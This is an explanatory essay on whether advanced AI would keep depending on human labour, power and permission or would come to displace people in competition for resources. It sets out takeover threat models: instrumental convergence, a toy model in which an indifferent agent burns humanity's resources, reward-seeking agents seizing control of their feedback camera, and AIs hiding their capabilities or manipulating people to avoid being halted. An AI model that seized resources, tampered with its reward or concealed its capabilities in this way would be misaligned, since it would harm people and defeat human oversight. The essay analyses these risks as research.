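# Would advanced AI depend on humans or replace them in a competition for resources?

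## What it would mean for AI to depend on humans or replace them

Building and running AI systems requires mines, chip factories, power stations and data centres, where people still do most of the work. AI researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether people would keep that role once AI systems could do the work better. They also disagree about whether people who lost it would lose the land, energy and materials they live on. In this dispute, an *AI population* is all the AI systems in use at one time, including copies, and *dependence* is that population's need for something that living humans supply. *Replacement* means that humans lose their productive role and then lose the resources they live on, either by force or because someone else pays more for them.

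A data centre in Abilene, Texas, illustrates how AI depends on humans today. It is the flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme by the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that four of the site's eight buildings were running in April 2026, with 0.6 gigawatts of capacity supplied partly by the grid and partly by an on-site gas plant. By Oracle's own count, reported in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), construction involved up to 9,000 people on the site and nearly 20 million hours of work.

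Running the site takes far fewer people. Mint's *The AI data-centre boom is a job-creation bust* put the permanent staff of the first facility at about 100. A cheese-packaging plant in the same town is expected to employ five times as many people in less than a third of the floor space. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the data centre's developer, Crusoe, had technicians, turbine plant operators and maintenance workers in mind.

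Those hundred or so people matter because the hardware breaks often. *HardwareDx* (2026), a paper on a repair system at Google, reports that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models), something fails every 15 to 18 minutes on average. For a smaller job, on about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every thousand servers, 78% of them caused by hardware. Chips that do not fail still wear out, and the research group AI Impacts estimates that they last five to seven years. Making new ones requires a supply chain in which engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on by apprenticeship.

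Machines have begun to do parts of this work. The Google system diagnoses which repair a faulty machine needs, which used to depend on rules people maintained by hand, and it has run for six months in more than 50 clusters. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. But the robots are slower than technicians, and the technology site tbreak adds that they struggle with cables on the floor and sometimes need a person to open the door.

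Suppose machines did all of it, from the mine to the server rack. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls the result self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that could go on copying themselves even if every human died. At Abilene today, people can ask for something in return for their work, because if they all stopped, the AI would sooner or later stop too. That is *leverage*, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to make that party worse off. Once robots do the wiring, a strike would give people very little leverage. The AI population would also lose one reason to keep people alive, though it might have others. Its demand for electricity, land and metal would grow, because the robots would need them too.

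There could be a long stage between dependence and replacement. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI model makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. (Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, doubts that people would put up with it.) The AI in that society needs people for physical work that takes little skill. Almost any worker could replace another, so workers would have little bargaining power unless a great many walked out together.

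### Five outcomes

At least five different things could happen. It is easy to overlook most of them by concluding that AI will kill us because it will not need us, or that we will be fine because it needs us.

1. AI needs humans. Without something they supply, the AI population shrinks or stops, as it would at Abilene.
2. AI trades with humans. It could get by without them, but it gets more by exchange than by doing everything itself, in the way that a restaurant with an oven may still buy its bread.
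3. AI leaves humans alone. It buys nothing from them and takes nothing they have, because it finds what it wants elsewhere.
4. AI outbids humans. It pays more than they can for land, power or labour, and they go without. Nobody has to break a law.
5. AI removes humans by force.

An AI that became self-sufficient would no longer need humans, but it might still trade with them. Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well past self-sufficiency at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any goal in the physical world. Until then, they might still have physical labour worth buying.

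The market for electricians in Abilene shows outbidding on a small scale. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm there, told The Texas Tribune that he can pay $20 an hour, while the Stargate data centre pays $35 plus overtime and expenses. He lost five workers to it. A local builder said that his houses now take two months longer to finish. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* cites a 2026 survey in which 58% of construction firms said data centres were increasing competition for workers. The delays in Abilene did not require anyone at Stargate to want fewer houses there. The bidders here are companies, not AIs, and the electricians came out ahead, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

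Several of the five can hold at once. The Abilene project needs electricians, trades with them and outbids local builders for them. Force and need can also overlap. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. But an AI population that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would not survive either.

### Need, good treatment and survival

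Whether an AI population needs people, whether it treats them well, and whether people survive are separate questions. The answer to any one of them could be yes even if the answers to the other two are no.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or make chips. An AI with plans for the future ought to see that and hold back. But one that overestimated its ability to run a grid, or did not value its own survival, might kill everyone even though it still depended on them.

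AI could treat humans well without needing them, as society does with pensioners and pets. But good treatment would not guarantee humanity's survival in the long run. In a comment under the AI Impacts post, a reader imagines AI making life so engaging that people stop having children, so the population dwindles even though everyone alive does well.

People might also survive with neither of the other two, for example on poor land that machines had no use for. In the thread *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* on the forum LessWrong, one participant takes slight caring about something to mean a willingness to devote between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources to it. A share that small might be enough to keep humanity alive, though not necessarily to let people live well.

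Most real cases are mixtures. Farmers need their hens and breed them in enormous numbers, but many hens live badly. American farmers needed horses and mules until tractors and motor vehicles arrived, and then the country lost most of them (Mohseni, 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*). The builders at Abilene are in a much better position. They earn well because the site cannot do without them and they can take their skills elsewhere. Even so, TIME (2026) found that three accidents in 2025 left workers with leg fractures, and a project manager attributed one of the accidents to people rushing. Oracle disputes TIME's account, with Souders putting the site's incident rate at about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark. Whoever is right, the builders' safety depends on inspectors and the law as well as on how hard the builders are to replace.

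### What AI takes from humans now

Six inputs cover most of what an AI population gets from people. Some are *rival resources*, which only one party can use at a time.

| Input | What people supply | Rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Mining, shipping, building, wiring, repair | Yes. An electrician's hour goes to one job |
| Chips | Design, and the running of the factories | Yes. A chip busy with one task is not free for another |
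| Power | Building and running power plants and the grid | Yes |
| Data | Text, code and recordings of skilled work | No, once recorded. The time it takes to make new data is rival |
| Judgement | Choosing what to build, checking results, tracing odd faults | Advice can go to everyone. The adviser's time cannot |
| Legal permission | Permits, licences, votes | No. A town does not use it up by granting it, but it can refuse |

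AI also depends on people for judgement and permission, which are easier to overlook than concrete and turbines. In the 32,000-GPU job, processors sometimes returned wrong numbers without an error message, and engineers often had to investigate by hand. As for permission, Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site, has banned future data centres, and that the Michigan site faces local opposition.

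AI depends on humans for what only people can supply, which for now includes labour, judgement, fresh data and permission. It competes with them for things people also use, such as power, and the land and raw materials needed for both power and chips. Labour falls into both categories. If robots replaced the electricians, the data centre would no longer need them or compete with Abilene's builders for their time, but it would still need as much power and land as before.

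### Goals and benchmarks

Much of the dispute is about what an AI would want, meaning what it would reliably act to bring about. Mohseni, for one, makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to a final goal. An AI built to prove theorems might want proofs for their own sake and electricity only because it needs power to find them. A goal is *satiable* if a limited amount of resources achieves it almost fully, as with proving one particular theorem, and *insatiable* if more resources always bring a worthwhile gain. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would have an insatiable goal, because it could always use another power station.

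An *aligned AI* gives weight to human interests for their own sake. It might spare a farm on a good site for a data centre because it cares what happens to the farmer. A *misaligned AI* gives those interests too little weight or none. An AI that clears the farm because power lines are close counts as misaligned here, even if it doesn't dislike anyone.

Two benchmarks measure how humans fare. The *pre-AI baseline* is how well off humans were before advanced AI existed. The *disagreement point* is what each party would get if bargaining failed. Suppose a family had an income of 100 before AI, and would have 30 if it reached no deal, because AI firms had bought up the land and power around it. An offer of 50 is better than 30, so the family accepts. The bargain is peaceful and voluntary, but it leaves the family half as well off as it was before AI. In *mutualism*, a term from biology, both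 parties must be better off than each would be without the other, so a voluntary bargain is not enough. Mohseni's model of bargaining between humans and AI depends on the gap between the two benchmarks.

### The four positions and what divides them

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI cannot maintain itself without human inputs, and that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. The opposing view is that an AI with open-ended goals would want the land, energy and materials humans use, and would take them once it could. Some economists and legal scholars expect humans and AI to trade instead. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that because the total amount of AI is limited, most people might still have well-paid work even if AI were better at every task. A fourth view,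 close to that of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his coauthors, is that humans could be displaced without any AI intending it, because states and economies have served people partly because they needed their labour and thought, and AI could remove that need.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous if every step from mining to cable-laying ran without people. Their disagreement with the competition view is therefore partly about how long AI will need human labour, data and judgement, and whether that need will ever end.

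Another question is what advanced AIs will want, and whether a limited amount of it would be enough for them. The competition view depends heavily on the answer. The view that humans could be displaced by accident hardly depends on it, since a company can outbid a household whatever its software wants. The behaviour of current AI systems when resources run short offers some early evidence about what AIs want, but these systems are still weak compared with the ones in dispute. The remaining question is how much humans could bargain for as the need for them shrinks, and whether they would have to reach an agreement before that happens.

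## The case that AI would depend on humans and preserve them

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and colleagues, three academics in Montreal and a vice president at Google, argued in an essay for the magazine Noema that this was a mistake. They accept that AI could cause human extinction but think it very unlikely, largely because AI depends on what people provide.

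The case for dependence starts from the claim that intelligence doesn't determine whether one species wipes out another. In the Late Devonian, plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, presumably including many that were more intelligent than plants. This example is a response to the common argument that an AI more intelligent than humans would wipe them out, as humans wiped out less intelligent species. The rest of the case for dependence has four steps.

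1. When one species drives another extinct, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming the other species, or by changing the climate or habitat that the other species lives in.
2. AI as it stands does none of these things to humans.
3. Humans supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and AI cannot maintain itself without them.
4. A superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humans at almost any cognitive task, would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, since humans are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to humans.

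They conclude that mutualism between humans and AI is far more likely than competition.

The claim about hunting is the easiest to accept, because an AI has no body to hunt with and, to kill on a large scale, would need control of weapons built by people. Richards and colleagues want people to do everything they can to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, which they consider dangerous with or without superintelligence. On climate, they wrote in 2023 that AI produced a tiny share of computing's total emissions, and that people would decide how much AI's emissions grew. People have since chosen to give the Abilene site its own gas plant.

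The claim about competition is weaker. Richards and colleagues say that AI does not compete with people for resources because people give it the resources. But people can give AI resources and still compete with it for them, as happened with the electricians in Abilene. The Devonian example doesn't do much to support the claim either. If plants could help cause a mass extinction without being clever or hostile, an AI might not need to be either to cause one.

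The comparison with oxygen has a problem too. People need plants and would not choose to destroy them all, but they still cut down many trees, since felling one tree doesn't leave the logger short of air. Many AI systems with different goals could be in a similar position. Each might take a little land or power from people without noticeably reducing the human labour they all relied on. So the argument works best for a single AI, or a well-coordinated group, that considers the combined effect of its actions.

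Richards and colleagues concede that the protection would end if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines and shipping to power plants and chip factories. A superintelligence might then decide to kill people because it saw them as a drain on resources. Richards and colleagues do not expect such an economy in the foreseeable future, though forecasters would have to estimate how soon it could arrive.

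### Lovelock's argument from heat

The British scientist James Lovelock proposed Gaia theory, which treats the Earth's rocks, air, oceans and living things as one system that keeps the planet habitable. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he argued that intelligent machines would need that system as much as people do, because they too would have to keep cool. This reason for preserving life would still apply once capable robots existed.

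The Sun has become about 20% brighter over the past 3.5 billion years, by Lovelock's figures. He argued that this would have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilised it if life had not taken carbon dioxide out of the air. Some marine algae, for instance, grow shells of calcium carbonate, which sink and end up as chalk. Lovelock's *Gaia's Fever* puts the limit for any life on an ocean planet at an average of 47°C, compared with about 15°C on Earth today. A robot could work at 47°C, but he worried that the heating would then feed on itself, because a hotter sea puts more water vapour into the air and the vapour traps more heat. Eventually the air at the surface would turn into a kind of steam that dissolves rock.

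Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, writes that machines will need "us and the whole organic world" to regulate the climate, and that humans and machines will therefore not go to war. These machines, which he calls cyborgs although they would contain no flesh, would have a reason to look after living things. Automating every mine and factory would not end this kind of dependence.

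Scientists have long argued over Gaia theory. Even Andrew Watson, who built a computer model of a self-regulating planet with Lovelock, came to doubt that life normally regulates a planet's climate, according to *Our Cyborg Progeny*, the London Review of Books' review of *Novacene*. He suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to be stable. But Lovelock's argument about machines requires only that living things remove a lot of carbon dioxide, which is much less controversial.

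But plants and algae do the removing, and the same review points out that it is not at all clear why the machines would need humans. Asked about this in *James Lovelock*, a 2019 BBC Science Focus interview, Lovelock answered that people contribute at the level of intelligence rather than metabolism. But he also expected the cyborgs to be thousands of times more intelligent than people, so it is hard to see what people would add.

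In that interview, Lovelock also conceded that the cyborgs could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight and might eventually move somewhere more comfortable, though he could think of nowhere in the Solar System better than the Earth. The Sun's extra heat will become unbearable only in several hundred million years. He wanted to keep the Earth cool now because a large asteroid or volcano could disable the planet's cooling much sooner. Even so, his argument gives machines a reason to keep forests and plankton for a while, but a much weaker reason to keep people. He wrote that the cyborgs would need humans "initially at least".

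Lovelock also didn't promise that people would be in charge. He thought cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* took this to mean that humans might become pets and playthings. Lovelock didn't mind the comparison with plants, because people are fond of them.

### What keeps a mutualism stable

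Richards and colleagues also argue more generally that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species. It often does, but whether the cooperation lasts depends on what happens to a partner that stops contributing.

Peas and beans, for example, house bacteria in small lumps on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis* explains that a healthier plant can feed its bacteria better, which helps to hold the partnership together. But converting nitrogen takes a lot of energy, which bacteria could spend on their own growth if they took the food without converting any nitrogen.

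Plants might deal with such cheats by *partner choice*, letting in only good bacteria, or by *sanctions*, penalising bad ones after they have moved in. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* tested partner choice using a mutant strain that could not convert nitrogen but was otherwise identical to a useful strain. Pea plants could not tell the two apart before nodules formed, so they let both in. A plant in that position has to rely on sanctions, which *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* describes as much harder for inefficient bacteria to evade.

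Plants also evolve much more slowly than the bacteria, taking months or years to produce a new generation while the bacteria can divide within hours. This makes cheats much more likely to arise among the bacteria, according to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*. Several biologists have predicted that the partnership would decay if plants could not punish the cheats. Similarly, AI would change faster than humans, because developers can copy and modify software in far less time than it takes to raise a child, so humans would have to police the AI. Testing a model before release resembles partner choice. Mohseni counts it as a sanction when a developer retires a misaligned model or its customers leave.

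Sanctions only work on a partner that has something to lose, and in some partnerships both sides do. *Coevolution and the Effects of Climate Change on Interacting Species* describes a plant that gives more carbohydrate to the fungi that help it most, and fungi that team up only with the roots that supply the most carbohydrate. If the fungi found another source, the plant could no longer influence their behavior by giving them less. People have similar leverage over AI while it needs their work, and they would need some other kind once it no longer did.

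### Very unequal partners

Some mutualisms have lasted even though one partner is far more powerful. Mohseni considers several as a possible objection to his view that human–AI mutualism is unstable. He finds that the weaker partner survives either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction.

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that moved into another cell. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reports that 1,000 to 3,000 of the bacterial genes then disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus. Mohseni interprets this as giving the host control. Mitochondria have been enormously successful, but they can no longer live outside the cell.

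For about two decades, the evidence suggested that every organism with complex cells had mitochondria or some remnant of them. Microbes that live with little oxygen often have only shrunken remnants, some of which supply no energy. Most of these remnants still assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that the cell needs for essential proteins. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animal guts, turned out to have no remnant. When Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues sequenced its genome, they found none of the typical mitochondrial genes. Instead, the microbe had acquired a substitute, a bacterial set of genes for making the clusters elsewhere in the cell.

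This case seems to weaken the argument from mutualism, but its details are more reassuring than Mohseni's brief account. A relative of *Monocercomonoides* has the same substitute genes and still has a reduced organelle, which helps process amino acids. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has a remnant that supplies neither energy nor iron-sulphur clusters, but probably survives because it makes sulphur compounds the parasite needs to form cysts. A partner can therefore persist for a very long time by doing one small job. Complete loss is also extremely rare. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) reports no sign of mitochondria in three related species, but attributes this to a single loss about 100 million years ago.

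That rarity is probably weak evidence about AI, because the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* got the substitute genes by a lucky transfer from another organism. Engineers who want a substitute for human labour know what they are looking for and have budgets to find it. Besides, few people would be happy for humanity to survive as a remnant with one small job.

Domestication is the other long-lasting case, in which one partner gains a great deal of influence over the care and reproduction of the other. If humans were the domesticated partner, as in Lovelock's comparison to Kew Gardens, they might survive, but on terms set by the AI. American farmers didn't need to dislike their horses and mules to replace them with tractors and stop breeding the ones that were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

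Humans can currently own land, vote against machines that would replace them and refuse to build those machines. Horses had none of these powers when tractors replaced them, so their history is a better guide to what might happen if humans lost these powers than to what will happen while humans have them.

### Which humans would be safe

An AI population that needed people, and knew it, would still not need everyone. The Abilene site depends on its technicians, the workers who run the grid and the engineers who make replacement chips, but not obviously on a retired teacher in Lisbon. An AI could get all the help it needed by looking after these workers while letting the teacher go hungry. Even the workers might not do well, because Mohseni's model implies that an AI with enough bargaining power would give them only what kept them working, which could be less than they had before AI.

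Defenders of this view argue, plausibly, that in the near future an AI would need to keep a very large number of people beyond its chip engineers. The engineers need others to grow their food, treat their illnesses and train their successors, and those people need suppliers of their own. An AI would also find it hard to work out whom it could do without, because so much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads, and a mistake might cut off its supply of chips. Workers it could not replace might demand decent treatment for everyone else, if they stuck together.

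This reply becomes less convincing as machines take over more of the work. If an AI needed ten thousand people rather than a billion, it could identify them easily and feed them from a few farms. The reply also assumes that the engineers care about the teacher, so the AI's need for humans protects her only indirectly, through their goodwill.

### The reason to stop needing people

Needing someone is a reason to keep them alive, but also to look for a substitute. A country that imports all its gas will try to stay on good terms with the supplier, but may well build wind farms too. An AI that relied on people could expect them to strike, raise their prices or switch it off. Whatever its goals were, it would have a better chance of achieving them if people couldn't do those things. Even oxygen-producing plants have substitutes in some places, such as submarines, where the crew can make oxygen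 from water.

*Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes a similar case, an experiment on bacteria that had to exchange amino acids to survive. The mutualism broke down under stresses that threatened both partners. The researchers suggest that when a partnership keeps both sides from adapting, becoming autonomous may be the most effective way to cope. Unlike bacteria, an AI could plan to become autonomous. Companies are already working toward this for commercial reasons, as Google's repair system and Meta's robots show.

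Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to hurt them. That may be right if the AI wants nothing that humans have. But it doesn't support the case for dependence, because the AI's need for people would no longer protect them.

Richards and colleagues reply instead that people would have time to intervene. Copying software takes almost no time and computers can automate much of the work of improving it, but robots have to exist in the physical world, so robotics advances more slowly than AI. Fully automating the economy would therefore take a long time, and each major step towards it would be what they call a natural checkpoint. Giving AI control of powerful weapons and any large expansion of data centres and power plants would also be checkpoints. At each one, people could see that the danger was becoming more realistic and respond.

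An AI might be able to hide how capable it is, and Mohseni argues that it would have a motive to do so if it expected people to halt it. Hiding a mine that operates without human workers would be much harder. Checkpoints based on physical automation may therefore be more reliable than checkpoints based on tests of what a model can do.

But the claim about slow robotics is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Richards and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, an AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task, which would include designing robots and planning the factories that build them. Progress would not be instant, because the AI would still have to wait for factories to be built and prototypes to be tested, but it could be much faster than it was in 2023.

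A checkpoint also requires somebody with the power and a reason to stop. Richards and colleagues don't specify who this would be or which step would go too far. Most steps will look harmless and make money. A robot that reseats a cable endangers nobody, and neither does the next one, so the people in charge could approve every step without deciding that AI should be able to do without humans.

They consider the possibility that a superintelligence would manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies already train staff to recognise phishing emails. These measures could help against lies but would do little against an honest offer, such as a contract to build a power plant at a good price.

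Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction risk, but they would rather governments spent their limited attention on surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. However, their checkpoints will work only if someone tracks how much of the supply chain still needs people. Mohseni, who disagrees with them about mutualism, recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how far it still depends on human labour, chips and power.

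## The case that an AI seeking resources would take them from humans

An AI that no longer needed people would have one less reason to keep them alive, but that alone wouldn't be a reason to hurt them. The American computer scientist Omohundro offered a reason that doesn't involve malice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would try to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals sounded harmless. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so careful designers might be able to prevent them.

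Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose only final goal is to play good chess. It plays better with more computing power, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, adds that it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) extended the point to space, time, matter and usable energy, since more of them helps with almost any goal. The robot has no reason to care who gets hurt while it acquires these resources, because its goal is only about chess.

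Omohundro drew on economics to argue that an AI able to rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, which might otherwise keep it from pursuing chess single-mindedly. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never end up better off. In the limit, he argued, the AI would act as if it were maximising a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. This argument is about consistency and leaves open what the number would measure, which could be anything from chess wins to human happiness.

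In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined Omohundro's idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence. (Philosophers dispute how far this holds, and Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test it.) In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns as much matter as it can into paperclips. He also argued that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so an AI wouldn't come to share human values just by being intelligent.

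Together, these arguments lead from an AI's goals to human deaths in seven steps. The word in brackets gives the subject of each step.

1. More resources help an AI to achieve almost any open-ended goal. (Goals)
2. An AI with such a goal will therefore want more land, energy and matter. (Goals)
3. It gives human interests too little weight to hold back for their sake. (Goals)
4. The resources humans live on are useful to it, even after it has taken what it can get elsewhere. (Scarcity)
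5. It is able to take them, and doing so brings it more than trading for them would. (Power)
6. It can manage without the people it takes them from. (Power)
7. It takes them, and humans lose what they need to live.

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly argue for the first three steps. Step 5 is about the balance of strength. If it were false, an AI with terrible goals could do little damage. Step 6 is false as long as AI depends on people at places like Abilene.

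### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) formalized the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They think we might predict that a powerful AI would gather resources without knowing how, just as you can predict that a chess program much better than you will win even though you can't predict its next move. This is their reply to the many people who think nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do.

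The model universe is made up of separate regions, each in some state. One might be covered in farmland and another in solar panels. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. Technology also counts as a resource. For example, a rocket makes distant regions available.

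A *strategy* is a complete plan of actions and allocations, and it is *feasible* if the agent has what it needs at every step. The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, and U₁ is how much the agent values that state. The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total value.

Suppose humans live in region h. The agent is *indifferent* to h if U_h is the same whatever happens there. Such an agent might seem likely to leave people alone. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would ignore humanity, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to answer him.

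The proof relies on a *cheap lunch*, a course of action in a region that returns more resources than it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Let u be the best score the agent could achieve outside h using nothing from h. If a cheap lunch in h would supply the resources for a strategy that scores more than u, every optimal strategy takes resources from h. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from h can score at most u elsewhere, and h itself contributes the same amount whether or not the agent takes resources from it.

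A mild preference about the human region, h, doesn't necessarily protect it. Let D be the difference in value to the agent between the best and worst states of h. The agent will still take resources from h if they let it score more than u + D elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that these theorems aren't difficult. The theorems are also consistent with an agent that takes only a few resources from h, or buys them, because a purchase counts as an action that yields resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a more specific example to show an agent taking all the resources in the human region.

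### Ten blocks each

The example is a toy universe made of bits. A small version has two regions, one for the agent and one for humans. Each contains ten blocks, which can be on, off or burnt. At the start, the agent's blocks are all off and the humans' blocks are all on. Burning a block destroys it and gives the agent one unit of energy. Switching a block on or off uses one unit. At the end, the agent gets one point for every block that is on in its own region and nothing for blocks in the human region.

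If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to burn five of its own blocks to switch on the other five, so it scores 5. If it burns all ten human blocks, it can switch on all ten of its own and score 10. It therefore burns them all, although it has no goal of harming the humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that, as long as there are enough switched-off blocks elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all the blocks in the human region, or all but one.

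Now suppose the agent also gets w points for each human block still on at the end. Leaving the humans alone scores 5 + 10w, and burning all their blocks still scores 10. The agent spares the humans only if w is at least 0.5, meaning it cares about a human block at least half as much as about one of its own. If it cared a tenth as much, it would burn them all. The outcome is all or nothing because the agent's tenth block is worth as much to it as its first.

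Even a high value of w might not give people what they want. If they preferred some of their blocks off, an agent that valued the region for its switched-on blocks would still either switch those on or burn them for energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a powerful AI to act similarly if it cared about the part of the world where humans live but didn't share their complicated preferences about it.

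### When the agent would trade

The toy universe has no fighting or trade, but both are easy to add with invented numbers. Suppose the humans can destroy some of their blocks before the agent takes them, and would give the agent six units of energy in exchange for work that uses two, a net gain of four. The agent is again indifferent to the human region.

| What the agent does | Net energy from the human region | Agent's score |
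|---|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone | 0 | 5 |
| Seizes the blocks after the humans wreck eight | 2 | 6 |
| Trades | 4 | 7 |
| Seizes the blocks after the humans wreck two | 8 | 9 |
| Seizes all ten without a fight | 10 | 10 |

The agent trades if the humans can wreck eight blocks and attacks if they can wreck only two. This fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's general condition that an agent will trade only if it would gain less by seizing the resources, or if its goals rule out seizing them. They think it is reasonable to expect trade from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

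The AI's preferences are the same in every row, so years of honest trading wouldn't show that it had come to value people. It might trade while humans could wreck eight blocks, then attack once they could wreck only two. Leaving humans alone is the AI's worst option in the table, since even a fight with heavy losses gains it some energy. If it lost more energy in the fight than it gained, an AI indifferent to humans would leave them alone unless it could trade with them.

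Tipler's point about abundance doesn't change this much. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it might be easier to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt than on Earth. But an AI could do both. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, about as much energy as an adult eats, and the plants and other biomass on it hold roughly 100 million more. To show that an indifferent AI would pass this up, they argue, one has to show that taking it would cost more than it was worth. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of their institute, makes a similar argument about the sunlight that falls on Earth.)

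That seems right for an AI that has already spread through the solar system, but earlier on it might have to choose where to work. In the model, the agent can act in every region at every step, so working in the asteroid belt never limits what it can do on Earth. A real AI with a limited number of factories would start wherever the returns were best, which might or might not be where people live.

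### An agent protecting its reward

The chess robot and the paperclip maker have goals with no upper limit. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an AI could seek ever more energy even if there were a limit to how well it could do. Their argument concerned *reinforcement learning*, a method in which software receives a number, called a reward, and learns to act in ways that increase it.

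In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows this number to the agent, which receives it as its reward. The designers hope the agent will improve the world. But the agent's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so its experience can't show which of the two determines its reward.

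The agent can test whether its reward depends on what the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1. The state of the world matters to it only as a means to that end.

The argument relies on six assumptions:

1. An advanced agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with explanations of how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
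2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind.
4. It can test the explanations without giving up much reward.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough ways of acting can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any contest that it is possible to win.

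The first four assumptions explain why the agent would end up caring about the camera, and the last two explain why it could take control of the camera. The argument also relies on scarcity, which is not one of the assumptions but follows from the Earth's limited usable energy.

Even after the camera sees a 1, an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human could still damage it. The agent could reduce the risk with a thicker wall, a second wall around the first, or a fleet of machines to deflect asteroids. Each of these needs energy, and the risk never falls to exactly zero, so the agent always has a use for more. People need energy too, to grow food and light their homes. An agent that took a field's sunlight to power its defences would leave none for the crops. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave no energy for humans to live on.

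The argument shows that a cap on the reward doesn't by itself make a goal satiable. But the gains from extra energy soon become tiny. Suppose the camera has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the agent could halve that chance by taking the last of the world's farmland, raising its expected reward by half a millionth. An agent that cared about nothing else would take the land, but giving human survival even a thousandth of the weight it gave its reward would be enough to stop it. In the block universe, the agent had to care about human blocks half as much as its own before it spared them, so much less concern for people is enough here, at least once the camera is fairly safe.

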